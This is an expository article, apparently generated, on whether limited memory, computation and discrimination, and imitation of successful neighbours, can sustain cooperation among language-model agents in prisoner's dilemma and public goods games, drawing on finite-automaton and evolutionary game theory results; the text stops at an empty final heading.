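# Limited Capacity and Imitation as Sources of Cooperation among Language-Model Agents

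## What do limited capacity and copying neighbours mean for language-model agents?

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model chooses the actions, or writes the strategy that chooses them. People use such agents for work that involves interacting with agents serving someone else. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, give the example of many AI assistants sharing an online service that can answer only a limited number of requests. Each assistant serves its own user best by using the service heavily, but if too many do so, the service slows down for everyone. A situation like this, in which each party gains by acting selfishly but all do worse if all do so, is called a social dilemma.

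In *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020) proposed a field of research on how people and machines can improve their joint welfare, and built it around agents' need for understanding of one another, communication, commitments and institutions. Two older ideas require less of agents. The first is that limits on what an agent can remember, compute or distinguish may help it cooperate, since an agent that cannot work out how to exploit its partner will not do so. The second is that cooperation may spread if agents copy neighbours who do well. Both can fail, because forgetting can also erase the reason to cooperate, and the neighbour who does best may be one who cheats.

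### The games

The standard model of a social dilemma is the prisoner's dilemma. Two players choose at the same moment whether to cooperate or defect, and the two choices together fix what each of them earns. With the most common payoffs the game looks like this, the row player's payoff standing first in each cell:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
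| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting earns 5 rather than 3 if the partner cooperates, and 1 rather than 0 if the partner defects. Because defection earns more in both cases, two players who each maximize their own payoff will defect and earn 1 each, although they would have earned 3 each by cooperating. Mutual defection is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, a combination of strategies from which no player can gain by changing its own strategy alone. An equilibrium is stable but need not be good for the players, and this one gives the pair the smallest total of the four outcomes.

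The donation game is a simple form of the prisoner's dilemma. A player who cooperates loses c and gives the other player a larger benefit b, while a player who defects does nothing. In the simultaneous version described in *The Reciprocity Gradient* (2026), each player gets b − c if both cooperate and nothing if both defect. If only one cooperates, that player loses c and the other gains b. The game gets harder as the ratio b/c falls. *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas* (2026) fixes b at 1 and lets the players cooperate with frequencies γ₁ and γ₂, so their payoffs add up to (1 − c)(γ₁ + γ₂). The total gain from cooperation shrinks as c approaches 1, and at c = 1 a gift only moves value from one player to the other. The language-model agents in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) played a much easier game, with c = 1 and b = 5. In a one-sided version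 called the donor game, only the giver has a choice. *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (2024) uses it to study reputation, where the reward for helping comes from third parties rather than from the player who received the help.

The public goods game extends the dilemma to groups. Each of n players has one unit and either contributes it or keeps it. The game multiplies the contributions by k and shares the result equally among all players, including those who kept their unit. With n_c contributors, a player earns n_c·k/n, plus 1 if it kept its unit. Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, used groups of four and doubled the contributions. Each player then ends with 2 units if all contribute and 1 if nobody does. But a contributor gets back only half of the unit it gave, so a lone free-rider ends with 2.5 units while the three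 contributors end with 1.5 each. With the same multiplier, the temptation to free-ride is stronger in larger groups. In a group of 64, one of the sizes that Willis and colleagues tested, a contributor would get back only about 0.03 of its unit.

### Repeated play and the known last round

When the same players meet repeatedly, each can respond to a defection in a later round. A strategy for a repeated game is a rule that gives an action for every possible history of play. Two common short strategies are tit-for-tat and grim trigger. Tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's previous action. The political scientist Robert Axelrod made the repeated game famous in the early 1980s with two computer tournaments, and tit-for-tat won both. Grim trigger cooperates until the first defection and then always defects.

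Whether such threats work depends on δ, the probability that the game continues after each round. Against grim trigger, with the payoffs in the table, a player who always cooperates can expect a total of 3/(1 − δ). A player who defects from the start gets 5 once and 1 in every later round, for an expected total of 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperation does at least as well when δ is 1/2 or more. Against tit-for-tat the threshold rises to 2/3, because a defector can restore cooperation by cooperating once and then defect again, alternating between payoffs of 5 and 0. In the donation game, the grim-trigger threshold is c/b. Experimenters often set δ far above these thresholds. In *The Memory Curse*, for example, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) set it at 0.99 and told their agents that the chance of another round was high.

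None of this guarantees cooperation. Permanent mutual defection remains an equilibrium at every δ, and the folk theorem establishes that, if players give future payoffs enough weight, there are equilibria with any frequency of mutual cooperation between never and always. Mistakes can also disrupt cooperation. Under grim trigger, a single mistake ends it for good, and between two tit-for-tat players, a mistake sets off a long run of alternating defections. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), any constant error rate below one half lowers a tit-for-tat pair's average payoff in a long game to that of two players who choose at random, which is 2.25 a round instead of 3 with the table's payoffs.

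The thresholds above also assume that nobody knows which round is the last. Suppose both players know that the game ends after round 100. Both defect in round 100, because there are no later rounds for their choice to affect. Both can foresee this, so nothing they do in round 99 can change what happens in round 100, and they defect in round 99 as well. The same reasoning applies to round 98 and every earlier round. By this argument, called backward induction, two fully rational players who are each certain of the other's rationality never cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma of known length, however long it is.

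In 1950 Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation had two colleagues play a prisoner's dilemma a hundred times, and the pair did not settle into constant defection. John Nash, who commented on a draft of the report, attributed this partly to people's inability to reason backwards through a hundred moves. His remark foreshadowed a large literature on bounded rationality, the study of players whose capacities fall short of the theoretical ideal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it as somewhat unfortunate that this explanation traces cooperation to "deficiencies of knowledge or ability" rather than to any extra capacity. The entry also warns that the same relaxed assumptions that allow highly cooperative equilibria allow many highly uncooperative ones.

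### Four kinds of limit

"Limited capacity" covers at least four things, and an agent can be short of one while having plenty of the others.

Memory is the number of past rounds a strategy can use. Tit-for-tat needs one. In *Evolutionary games on graphs*, Szabó and Fáth give a formula for the number of strategies available to a player who remembers M rounds. For two players with two actions each, it gives 16 strategies at M = 1, 65,536 at M = 2 and about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ at M = 3. For a language-model agent, the equivalent of memory is history length, the number of past rounds the agent can see when it chooses. Liu and colleagues tried nine history lengths from 0 to 80. A designer sets this limit by cutting the text, often well before it fills the model's context window. Unlike people, who keep a sparse, compressed version of the past, the agent sees each past round either in full or not at all.

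A limit on computation restricts the procedure that turns the record of play into a choice. Halpern (2008), in *Computer Science and Game Theory*, counts 2^(2ⁿ − 1) strategies in a prisoner's dilemma of n rounds. For ten rounds that number has 308 digits, far too many strategies to check one by one for a best reply. The usual model of a player with limited computation is a finite automaton, a strategy with a fixed number of internal states. Tit-for-tat needs two states, one for cooperating and one for defecting. A limit on states differs from a limit on memory. To cooperate for 99 rounds and defect in the hundredth, a player needs no record of its partner's moves, but an automaton needs a hundred states to count the rounds. A tight enough limit on states therefore removes the last-round defection from which backward induction starts, and theorists have proved that such limits can make cooperation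 an equilibrium in games of known length. For a language-model agent, the counterpart is the complexity of the strategy that the model writes. Willis and colleagues had each model describe a strategy in words and then translate it into Python code, which played the whole game without consulting the model again.

Depth of reasoning is the number of steps a player works through before it chooses, either rounds it looks ahead or layers of "what does the other expect of me". Backward induction over a hundred rounds is an extreme case. The nearest equivalent in a language model is explicit reasoning, the text a model writes before it gives its choice. Li and Shirado varied it in two ways. They prompted OpenAI's GPT-4o to break its decision into as many as 15 steps, and they compared ordinary models with ones built to reason at length, such as OpenAI's o1. Explicit reasoning matches the theoretical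 notion of depth only loosely. A long text may keep returning to a single consideration, so its length measures effort better than depth. Li and Shirado also acknowledge that models such as GPT-4o show some reasoning without being specially designed for it.

Agents can also be limited in their ability to tell situations apart. A player who cannot distinguish two situations has to act the same way in both, even if it would do better to cooperate in one and defect in the other. Sometimes the game doesn't provide the necessary information. In the games of Willis and colleagues, each agent learns how many players cooperated in the previous round but not which ones, so it cannot single out a free-rider. In other cases the information is in the prompt but the model misreads it. Willis and colleagues cite earlier findings that language models can miss a pattern as basic as an opponent mirroring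 their moves, and that the framing of a scenario can change both how a model understands the task and how it behaves. Partly for this reason, they asked models to write strategies instead of choosing move by move.

Experiments rarely change one of these limits without affecting others. A longer history gives a model more to remember and more to misread, and it may change what the model reasons about. If cooperation falls when the history grows from 2 rounds to 80, the fall alone does not show which limit caused it.

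### Copying

A copying rule fixes whose behaviour an agent adopts and how readily. Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez (2009), in *Evolutionary game theory*, describe several. Under "follow the best", an agent looks at all its neighbours and adopts the strategy of the one with the highest payoff, provided that payoff beats its own. Under proportional imitation it picks one neighbour at random and, if that neighbour earned more, copies it with a probability proportional to the difference. It never copies a neighbour who earned less. The Fermi rule also starts from a randomly chosen neighbour, but the probability of copying rises smoothly with the neighbour's advantage:

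p = 1/(1 + exp(−β(π_j − π_i)))

Here π_i is the agent's own payoff, π_j is the neighbour's, and β sets how strongly payoff differences count. If the agent earned 1, the neighbour earned 3, and β = 1, the agent copies the neighbour with probability 1/(1 + e⁻²), or about 0.88. If the payoffs are swapped, the probability is about 0.12. *The Tragedy of the AI Commons* (2020) points out that an agent under this rule may switch to a strictly worse strategy. With the original payoffs, an agent following the best would copy the neighbour with certainty if nobody else nearby had earned more. Under proportional imitation, scaled so that the widest gap in the payoff table makes copying certain, the probability would be 0.4.

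*Opportunistic Migration in Spatial Evolutionary Games* (2013) describes the two extremes of β. When β is near zero, the agent copies its neighbour with a probability of about one half, whatever their payoffs. When β is very large, the agent copies whenever the neighbour earned more and otherwise stays as it is. The effect of a given β depends on the scale of the payoffs. Willis and colleagues also set β = 1, but they rescaled payoffs to lie between 0 and 1, so even the largest possible gap in their simulations gives a copying probability of only 0.73.

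All these rules spare the agent any analysis of the game, so copying is itself a way of getting by with limited capacity. A player using best response, by contrast, has to work out which strategy would give the highest payoff against its neighbours' current choices. But copying alone does not produce cooperation. Roca and colleagues show that in a well-mixed population, where anyone may meet anyone, proportional imitation takes every prisoner's dilemma to full defection, whatever the initial share of cooperators. Defectors get higher payoffs than cooperators in any such mixture, so others copy the defectors. For copying to help, something else has to bring cooperators together, such as a network in which each agent deals only with a few fixed neighbours.

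Payoff-based copying is easy to confuse with conditional cooperation. An agent that copies by payoff adopts another's behaviour because the other earned more, while a conditional cooperator cooperates more when others have cooperated, whatever they earned. Tit-for-tat copies its partner's last move regardless of the partner's earnings. In the four-player public goods game, suppose a contributor sees two others contribute and one hold back. The contributors earned 1.5 and the free-rider 2.5. If the player copies the highest earner, it keeps its unit in the next round. If it is a conditional cooperator that requires at least two cooperating partners, which Willis and colleagues write as CC(2), it contributes again. When everyone in a group drifts towards the same action, either rule could be the cause. Only cases like this one, where the best-paid neighbour and the majority acted differently,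 can distinguish the two rules.

It also matters whether the agents or their users do the copying. An agent may change its own behaviour during play after seeing what a neighbour earned. Or a user whose assistant performs poorly may switch to the model and instructions that worked better for an acquaintance. Willis and colleagues simulate 512 such users. Each can learn which model another user chose, whether the instruction was selfish or collective, and how well the combination performed, but not the strategy the assistant follows. Users therefore copy a choice of model and attitude, and the newly adopted assistant may play differently from the one that prompted the switch.

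For both limited capacity and copying, we need to know whether the mechanism produces cooperation among agents that share it, and whether that cooperation survives when they meet agents that don't. A mechanism may do one without the other. Two players who cannot count to a hundred may cooperate throughout a hundred-round game, but a partner who can count has an incentive to defect in the last round. Agents that copy their highest-scoring neighbour may settle on cooperation, but if a newcomer that copies nobody and always defects becomes the highest-scoring neighbour, the agents around it will copy its defection.

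## Can limits on computation make cooperation rational in repeated games?

Backward induction starts from a defection in the last round, which a player can time only if it can tell when that round has come. Game theorists use finite automata to study players who may be unable to tell. Neyman, in *Cooperation, Repetition, and Automata*, defines such a machine by a set of states, a starting state, a rule that assigns an action to each state, and a rule that picks the next state from the current one and the partner's latest action. The machine's size is its number of states, and its only memory of the game is its current state.

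Grim trigger and tit-for-tat each need two states. Tit-for-tat returns to its cooperating state when the partner next cooperates, while grim trigger never leaves its defecting state.

Each player picks a machine before the game, and the machines then play every round. A cap on machine size only removes some of the available strategies. The players still want the highest payoff and still find the best machine the cap allows.

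### Counting to the last round

Suppose a machine with m states faces a partner who cooperates in every round. Because the partner's action never varies, the machine's next state depends only on its current one, so once it returns to an earlier state it repeats the same loop for the rest of the game. If the machine cooperates in each of the first m rounds, then either it has visited all m states and all of them are cooperating states, or it has entered a loop of cooperating states. In both cases, it never defects. A machine that first defects in round r therefore needs at least r states, r − 1 to count the cooperative rounds and one to defect.

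In a ten-round game with the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a player who always cooperates with a grim trigger partner earns 30. A player who first defects in round r earns 3 in each earlier round, 5 in round r, and at most 1 in each later round, for a total of at most 2r + 12.

| First defection | States needed | Total payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Round 7 | 7 | 26 |
| Round 8 | 8 | 28 |
| Round 9 | 9 | 30 |
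| Round 10 | 10 | 32 |
| Never | 1 | 30 |

Against a grim-trigger machine, the only strategy that beats full cooperation is to cooperate until round 10 and then defect, which takes ten states. If neither player may use more than nine, two grim-trigger machines are in equilibrium. With a cap of nine states, the best deviation only ties with full cooperation, and with a cap of eight it scores 2 points less. A cap of one state is too tight, because a one-state machine either always cooperates or always defects. It cannot punish defection, so defection is again the only equilibrium.

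Tit-for-tat does less well in the same game. Consider a five-state machine that cooperates four times, defects once and starts over. Against tit-for-tat it earns 12 in the first four rounds, 5 in the fifth, 0 in the sixth, when tit-for-tat retaliates, 9 in the next three and 5 in the tenth. Its total is 31, one more than it would earn by always cooperating. If the payoff for exploiting a cooperator is 4 instead of 5, the same machine earns only 29, and two tit-for-tat machines are then in equilibrium under any cap from two to nine states. Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, uses a payoff of 4 in summarizing the small-machine result, which he states for caps of at least 2 and fewer than N states in a game of N rounds.

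Aaronson adds that both players must lack the memory to count to N, both must know this, both must know that the other knows it, and so on. Suppose that in the ten-round game your partner has nine states and wrongly believes that you have ten and will use them to defect in round 10. It expects 27 points from cooperating to the end and 30 from defecting in round 9, so it defects in round 9, even though you have too few states to carry out the plan it expects.

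Cooperation can nevertheless survive when only one player has a limit. Suppose one player can have at most seven states and the other any number. The limited player uses grim trigger. The other cooperates for nine rounds, defects in the tenth, and answers any earlier defection with permanent defection. The limited player ends with 27 points and its partner with 32. This is an equilibrium because a seven-state machine can earn at most 26 points by defecting. The limited player loses the last round but still earns far more than the 10 points it would get from mutual defection. With an eighth state, it would defect in round 8 and earn 28 points, so these strategies would no longer be an equilibrium.

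### Machines that are large enough to count

The argument so far requires machines with fewer states than the game has rounds. Neyman (1985), in *Bounded complexity justifies cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma*, proved that the caps can be much larger. For every whole number k, if a game of T rounds is long enough and both players' caps lie between T^(1/k) and T^k states, some equilibrium gives the players an average payoff within 1/k of the mutual-cooperation payoff. If 1,000 rounds is long enough for k = 3, the caps in a game of that length can lie anywhere between ten states and a billion.

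A machine with a million states can easily count to 1,000, so the simple counting argument no longer explains why it would cooperate. The equilibrium sustains cooperation by making the machine use its states for another task. In a simplified version, the players can send messages alongside their moves. Your partner opens with one of a million messages, chosen at random, and requires the same message back in every later round. If it gets anything else, it defects for the rest of the game. A machine with about a million states can set aside one for each message. To defect in round 1,000 after one particular message, it has to remember that message while counting, which takes about a thousand states, so it can no longer reply correctly to about a thousand other messages. The change gains 2 points with a probability of one in a million, but loses nearly all the gains from cooperation, some 2,000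 points, with a probability of about one in a thousand. The ordinary prisoner's dilemma has no separate messages, so the players encode them in their opening moves, and twenty rounds are enough to encode more than a million.

These equilibria are mathematically sound but implausible as descriptions of behaviour. Mor and Rosenschein, in *Time and the Prisoner's Dilemma*, object that cooperation here comes from "exhausting" the machine with a pattern so complex that following it takes up all its capacity, and that such a pattern breaks down when there is noise. Halpern (2008), in *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, finds the equilibria an unsatisfactory explanation of why people cooperate, because the strategies are complicated and the automata large. The objections about complexity don't apply to the ten-round example, where each player needs only two states, but the objection about noise does, because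 a player using grim trigger never cooperates again after the other defects, even by mistake.

Later work established how large the caps can be. As Neyman recounts, Christos Papadimitriou and Mihalis Yannakakis showed in 1994 that cooperation remains possible as long as the smaller cap grows more slowly than exponentially with the length of the game. Neyman's (1998) result in *Finitely Repeated Games with Finite Automata* likewise requires such a bound on only one of the two machines, provided that both have at least as many states as the game has rounds. If the caps grow exponentially and fast enough, cooperation vanishes. In a game of T rounds, a player choosing a move could face any of 2^T − 1 records of its partner's past moves, counting the empty record at the start. That is 1,023 records for ten rounds and about 1.3 × 10³⁰ for a hundred. A machine with one state for each record can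 carry out any strategy, so a cap of that size excludes nothing and backward induction applies in full.

Having the smaller machine hurts a player more in some games than in others. Neyman traces part of his interest in the subject to a 1983 conversation with the mathematician Alan Hoffman, who had wondered about this disadvantage in the early 1950s, when engineers were playing tic-tac-toe on the SEAC, an early computer. A fair game may become unfair when the players are restricted to using programs. In matching pennies, where one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ, a player with an exponentially larger machine can eventually predict the smaller one and win almost every round. Elchanan Ben-Porath proved that a less than exponential advantage is of almost no use in the long run. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player can always defect, which takes only one state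 and secures at least 1 point a round against any opponent. Superior capacity can therefore shift the division of the gains, as in the 27–32 split above, but cannot push anyone below the payoff of mutual defection.

The same guarantee explains why none of these theorems predicts cooperation. Two machines that always defect are in equilibrium under every cap, and when both caps grow with the number of rounds but stay well below exponential, the equilibrium payoffs approach the full range that the folk theorem gives for infinitely repeated games. A cap on computation adds cooperative equilibria to a game that had none, but something else has to lead the players to one of them.

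Selection over time may not sustain cooperation. Nachbar, in *Evolution in the finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma*, attributes cooperation's success in Axelrod's evolutionary simulation to the restricted set of strategies. In Nachbar's own simulations of games with a fixed end, strategies that exploit cooperation eventually eliminate it, although partial cooperation can flourish for long stretches first. The restriction in Axelrod's simulation came from the choice of entrants, not from any inability to count rounds, and it would have disappeared if mutation could have introduced the missing strategies.

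### Paying for states

A cap on the number of states gives players no reason to use fewer than it allows. In *Finite Automata Play the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Rubinstein (1986) instead gives players a preference for machines with fewer states. They care first about their average payoff in an infinitely repeated game, and they choose the smaller machine only when two machines earn the same. Even this minimal preference for smaller machines rules out full cooperation.

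Two grim-trigger machines that play each other cooperate forever, so neither ever enters the defecting state it would use to punish a defection. Either player can delete that state and earn exactly as much with a smaller machine. But the smaller machine always cooperates, and the best reply to it is to defect. Tit-for-tat fails in the same way. Rubinstein compares the loss of the unused threat to the way organizations and human abilities degenerate when people do not use them regularly.

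In his version of the game, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets −1. Two kinds of outcome survive, permanent defection and turn-taking, in which the players alternate in exploiting each other. In the simplest rotation, each player gets 3 in one round and −1 in the next, an average of 1, which is half of what each would get from mutual cooperation. Turn-taking survives because punishing a partner requires no extra state. If the partner defects when it is due to cooperate, the player stays in its defecting state, which it already needs for the rounds in which it gets 3.

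The result depends on Rubinstein's requirement that neither player would want to change its machine at any point during play. If players instead choose once and cannot change machines later, cooperation becomes possible again. One example uses a two-state machine that starts by defecting. If its partner also defects, it moves to a cooperating state and stays there until the partner defects, when it returns to the first state. Two such machines defect in round 1 and cooperate in every later round. Neither player can drop the defecting state, because the machine uses it in round 1, and a machine that always defects would average only 1.5 against this partner instead of 2. After round 1 the defecting state is no longer used, so a player who could change its machine then would remove that state.

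*The Structure of Nash Equilibrium in Repeated Games with Finite Automata* (Rubinstein and Abreu, 1988) identifies the payoffs possible under this weaker requirement. For symmetric games with two actions, when players compare long-run averages first and machine size second, every equilibrium payoff lies on one of the two diagonals of the payoff matrix. In a prisoner's dilemma, the players therefore mix either mutual cooperation with mutual defection or the two one-sided outcomes, but never outcomes from both diagonals. This is because a player that repeats an action only to keep count can delete the extra state and use its partner's next change of action as the signal instead. Payoffs on the diagonal that contains mutual cooperation are always attainable, including those at the mutual defection end.

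Simulated evolution gives a similar result. *Finite automata play repeated prisoners dilemma with information* used a genetic algorithm to evolve automata for the finitely repeated game, starting from a population that mostly defected. The automata converged on cooperation. Cooperation broke down when the fitness measure penalized large machines, but not when it penalized machines for how often they switched states. That fits Rubinstein's reasoning, since two cooperating machines hardly ever switch, and a penalty on switching does not lower a machine's fitness for having a threat it never uses.

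Joseph Halpern and Rafael Pass reached a more hopeful result for games of known length by penalizing memory use. In their framework, which Halpern summarizes, each player chooses a Turing machine, the standard theoretical model of a general-purpose computer, and the player's utility depends on both the outcome of the game and how much computation the machine does. The players discount later rounds, so a payoff in round m is multiplied by δ^m, with δ between 0.5 and 1. Without a memory penalty, the best reply to tit-for-tat is to play tit-for-tat until the last round and then defect. Defecting gains 2 points, worth 2δ^N in a game of N rounds, but the player needs extra memory to keep track of the round number. With δ = 0.9, the gain is worth about 0.7 in a ten-round game and about 0.00005 in a hundred-round game. A memory penalty of 0.001 outweighs the gain in any game of 73 rounds or more.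 However small the penalty, two tit-for-tat players have no reason to keep track of the round number if the game is long enough.

Rubinstein's argument poses a problem for this result, because tit-for-tat must respond to the partner's last move and constant cooperation does not. If responding is also penalized, constant cooperation earns the same payoff against tit-for-tat with a smaller penalty, and the equilibrium unravels as before. The result holds if the penalty applies only to remembering more than the latest move. A penalty on counting can therefore protect cooperation by removing the profitable deviation, while a penalty on keeping a threat in reserve can undermine it by removing the reason not to deviate.

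Halpern also considers the case in which using memory lowers only one player's payoff. That player uses tit-for-tat, and its partner cooperates until the last round and then defects. This matches the one-sided result of the ten-round game, with a penalty in place of a cap. The stronger player cooperates in the earlier rounds because its own profit depends on sustaining cooperation.

In Mor and Rosenschein's model, computation takes time. Their example is two software agents that meet on the Internet while collecting articles for their owners. Sending an empty packet costs $1, sending a useful one costs $2, and receiving a useful one is worth $3, which makes the exchange a prisoner's dilemma. The game lasts for a fixed number of clock ticks, and every comparison an agent makes takes at least one tick. If an agent has not moved by the end of a tick, it waits by default and neither side earns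 anything from the exchange. Grim trigger needs one comparison a round, to check the partner's last move. An agent that also checks whether the game is about to end needs a second comparison, so it misses a tick and triggers its partner's permanent defection. It loses more this way than it could gain by defecting in the last round. Unlike the patterns that exhaust a machine, this equilibrium requires no elaborate play. But Mor and Rosenschein point out that their bound does not hold if an agent can write down strategies for every possible game length beforehand and jump to the right one when it learns the length.

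### An agent that can read the round number

Most of these results assume that knowing the round uses some of a player's limited capacity. For a language-model agent this is often false. If the prompt states that this is round 10 of 10, the agent doesn't have to count. Neyman describes this kind of player as a time-dependent automaton, whose action depends on the round as well as on its state. It needs only one state to cooperate for nine rounds and defect in the tenth, so it can earn the 32 points that otherwise required ten states.

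A tighter cap on the number of states does not help either. Any time-dependent machine can switch to defection in a given round, in all of its states at once, without adding a state. Backward induction therefore applies in full again, however few states the players have. Halpern and Pass's result also fails here, because reading the round number from the prompt uses none of the agent's memory, and defecting remains profitable even when the gain is heavily discounted.

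Leaving out the round number does not restore the limit if the prompt contains the full record of play, since the agent can count the entries. Such an agent corresponds to an enormous automaton. After 99 rounds, the partner's moves alone could have produced 2⁹⁹ different prompts, and an agent able to respond differently to each would be in the exponential range where cooperation vanishes. The designer therefore also has to shorten the record. An agent that sees only the last few rounds, with no round number, keeps getting the same prompt while both sides cooperate. To defect for the first time in round 10, it would have to see at least nine past rounds. History length, which Liu and colleagues varied in their experiments, can therefore impose the kind of limit that the counting argument requires, but only if nothing else in the prompt reveals the round number.

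Tools and programs remove even that limit on an agent's ability to count rounds. A counter that runs to 1,000 has about a thousand states as an automaton, but a computer needs only ten bits to store it. An agent that can call such a counter, or keep a note for itself between rounds, has enough states for any game that people are likely to set it. The agents of Willis and colleagues fit the theory even less well because they write a Python program before play begins. A program can hold a rule for every game length, which is the case that Mor and Rosenschein exclude. Charging for tool calls or for the text that a model reads and writes could still discourage counting, but the charge would have to exceed the gain from the last defection. In a real transaction that gain may be large, while the counter costs a fraction of a cent.

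Limits on computation can also support cooperation when one player is a neural network. *Perceptron versus automaton in the finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma* (2010) studies a game between a finite automaton and a perceptron, a simple network that weighs its inputs and compares the total with a threshold. Each machine can play some strategies that the other cannot, but cooperation in almost all rounds can still be an equilibrium when both are bounded. The result depends on whether the bound restricts the player in the game at hand, and this bound does not restrict a large model with the round number in its prompt.

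The partner must also believe that the limit exists. A user who removes the round number from an assistant's prompt knows that the assistant cannot time a last-round defection, but the other side sees only the assistant's moves, and by Aaronson's condition a limit that only one side knows about is not enough. The other side also has to know that nobody will secretly restore the round number, which is tempting as soon as a competitor profits from having it.

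The automaton models leave out the effort of working out which rule of behaviour is best, and Rubinstein says that he does not deal with it. In his model, as in Neyman's, a player with unlimited powers of analysis chooses a machine with limited powers of execution. The limits are nearly reversed when language models write programs, because the program can count as far as anyone wants but the model writing it may not see why counting is useful. A model may read the round number correctly and still fail to reason backward from the last round to the first. If it cooperates for that reason, the relevant limit is on its reasoning, and the number of states available to it neither predicts nor explains its choice.

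## Do agents cooperate when they cannot tell situations apart?

An agent that reasons well may still cooperate if it cannot tell a one-off meeting from a repeated one without much effort, and so acts the same way in both. Cooperating may then be the better habit, because the agent can gain more from repeated meetings than it loses in one-off ones.

How common long relationships have to be follows from the donation game. Suppose a share p of meetings are repeated and last n rounds on average. Everyone in the population plays tit-for-tat, and one agent considers always defecting instead. If it keeps the cooperative habit, it earns b − c in a one-off meeting and n(b − c) in a repeated one. If it defects, it earns b in either, because its partner cooperates only in the first round. The cooperative habit earns more when

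p > c/((n − 1)(b − c))

With b = 3, c = 1 and relationships of five rounds, at least one meeting in eight has to be repeated for cooperation to be stable. With ten rounds, one in eighteen is enough. But the calculation assumes that the others already cooperate. Universal defection remains stable here too, whatever the share of repeated meetings.

### Betting on another meeting

Agents usually have some clue about whether they will meet again. *Evolution of direct reciprocity under uncertainty can explain human generosity* (Delton, Krasnow and colleagues, 2011) simulated populations of 500 agents that paired at random for one-off or repeated games. Each agent saw a number drawn from one of two overlapping bell curves, one for each kind of game, and used Bayes' rule to infer which kind was more likely. Each agent also inherited a probability of cooperating when it believed the game was one-off.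 This probability started near zero and could change through mutation and selection over 10,000 generations.

In one set of runs, half the games were repeated, b was 3 and c was 1. Agents that believed their game was one-off were wrong 16% of the time, yet they evolved to cooperate 87% of the time when repeated games averaged five rounds and 96% when they averaged ten. With a clearer signal, they were wrong only 7% of the time and still cooperated 47% of the time in the ten-round case.

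The threshold above explains these figures if p is the chance of a repeated game given what the agent has seen. A chance of 16% exceeds both thresholds, 12.5% for five rounds and 5.6% for ten. A chance of 7% is only just above the ten-round threshold, so cooperating has little advantage there. The best-response model that Delton and colleagues add to their simulations gives the same condition but also accounts for the chance that the partner will not cooperate.

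These agents can tell one-shot games from repeated ones, but they often cooperate anyway because acting on the difference is risky. *Are Humans Too Generous and Too Punitive?* (Krasnow and Delton, 2016) explains that an agent that defects by mistake may lose a lifelong relationship, which is worth far more than what it would give up by cooperating by mistake. In the simulations, the quality of the signal accounted for only about 1% of the variation in how often agents cooperated against their belief, compared with 33% for the chance that a repeated game would continue.

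A mistaken defection does this much damage only if the relationship cannot recover from it. In the simulations, an agent that starts by defecting goes on defecting for the whole game. If an agent instead defects once and then cooperates whenever it meets its tit-for-tat partner again, it suffers one round of retaliation before both cooperate. Cooperating from the start beats this cautious strategy only if the chance of a repeated game exceeds c/(δb), where δ is the probability of another round. For b = 3, c = 1 and an average of five rounds, that threshold is about 42% instead of 12.5%, so a 16% chance no longer justifies cooperation. Replying to critics who raised forgiving and hesitant strategies, Delton and colleagues maintain that selection should generally favour generosity wherever cooperation brings gains and agents cannot be sure that a game is one-off. They may be right that selection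 favours generosity, but the amount depends on how easily partners forgive.

Matthew Zefferman draws the opposite conclusion in *Direct Reciprocity Under Uncertainty Does Not Explain One-shot Cooperation*. Repeated games have many equilibria, and Zefferman argues that an agent does better to learn the local norm than to assume that cooperation is beneficial. According to *Super-additive cooperation*, a University of Lausanne talk, repeated interaction alone does not reliably support cooperation when agents can choose how much to give instead of just whether to give.

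### Paying to find out

*Intuition, deliberation, and the evolution of cooperation* (Bear and Rand, 2016) models agents that must give up some of their payoff to get information, whereas Delton and colleagues' agents get it without giving anything up. Each game is repeated with probability p and is otherwise a one-off donation game. The model treats a whole repeated game as a single choice. Both players get b − c if both cooperate, and both get nothing otherwise, because retaliation cancels whatever a defector gains.

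Before choosing, each agent draws a cost of deliberation, with every value between 0 and a maximum d equally likely. If the cost is no higher than the agent's limit m, the agent deliberates, learns which kind of game it is in and can choose accordingly. If the cost is higher, the agent acts on intuition, which is the same in both kinds of game. The limit, the intuitive response and the responses after deliberation all evolve. Bear and Rand look for strategies that no mutant can invade. Where more than one exists, they assume selection favours the strategy that earns more in a population split evenly between them.

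Only two strategies survive. The intuitive defector always defects, never deliberates, and is stable at every p. The dual-process cooperator cooperates by intuition and deliberates to find one-off games in which it can defect. It is stable when p > c/b. Its limit is m = c(1 − p), because deliberating saves it the cost c in the share 1 − p of games that are one-off. The condition p > c/b is stricter than the earlier threshold because this model gives a whole relationship no more weight than a one-off game.

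*Co-evolution of cooperation and cognition* (Bear, Kagan and Rand, 2017) illustrates the model with b = 4, c = 1 and d = 1. The dual-process cooperator overtakes the intuitive defector once about 30% of games are repeated. If half are repeated, its limit is 0.5, so it deliberates half the time. It cooperates in every repeated game and in half of the one-off games. If 80% are repeated, it deliberates a fifth of the time and cooperates in 96% of all games.

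Deliberation can only reduce cooperation here, because agents that defect by intuition eventually stop deliberating. Suppose that a fifth of games are repeated and that all agents defect by intuition but deliberate whenever it costs at most 0.5. Finding out that a game is repeated gains an agent 3, but only if its partner has found out too, which happens half the time. The expected gain from deliberating is therefore 0.2 × 3 × 0.5 = 0.3, so the agent should lower its limit to 0.3. Once everyone does so, the gain falls to 0.18. As agents keep lowering their limits, it falls to about 0.11, and eventually nobody deliberates.

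This result applies to a single choice, but across a population deliberation can have the opposite effect and increase cooperation. If agents could not deliberate, the same even-split comparison would favour the cooperative habit only when more than 40% of games were repeated. Deliberation lowers this threshold to about 30%, because an agent that can sometimes avoid giving to strangers loses less by keeping the habit. If 35% of games were repeated, a population that could not deliberate would settle on defection, while one that could would cooperate in every repeated game and about a third of the one-off games.

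### When deliberation raises cooperation

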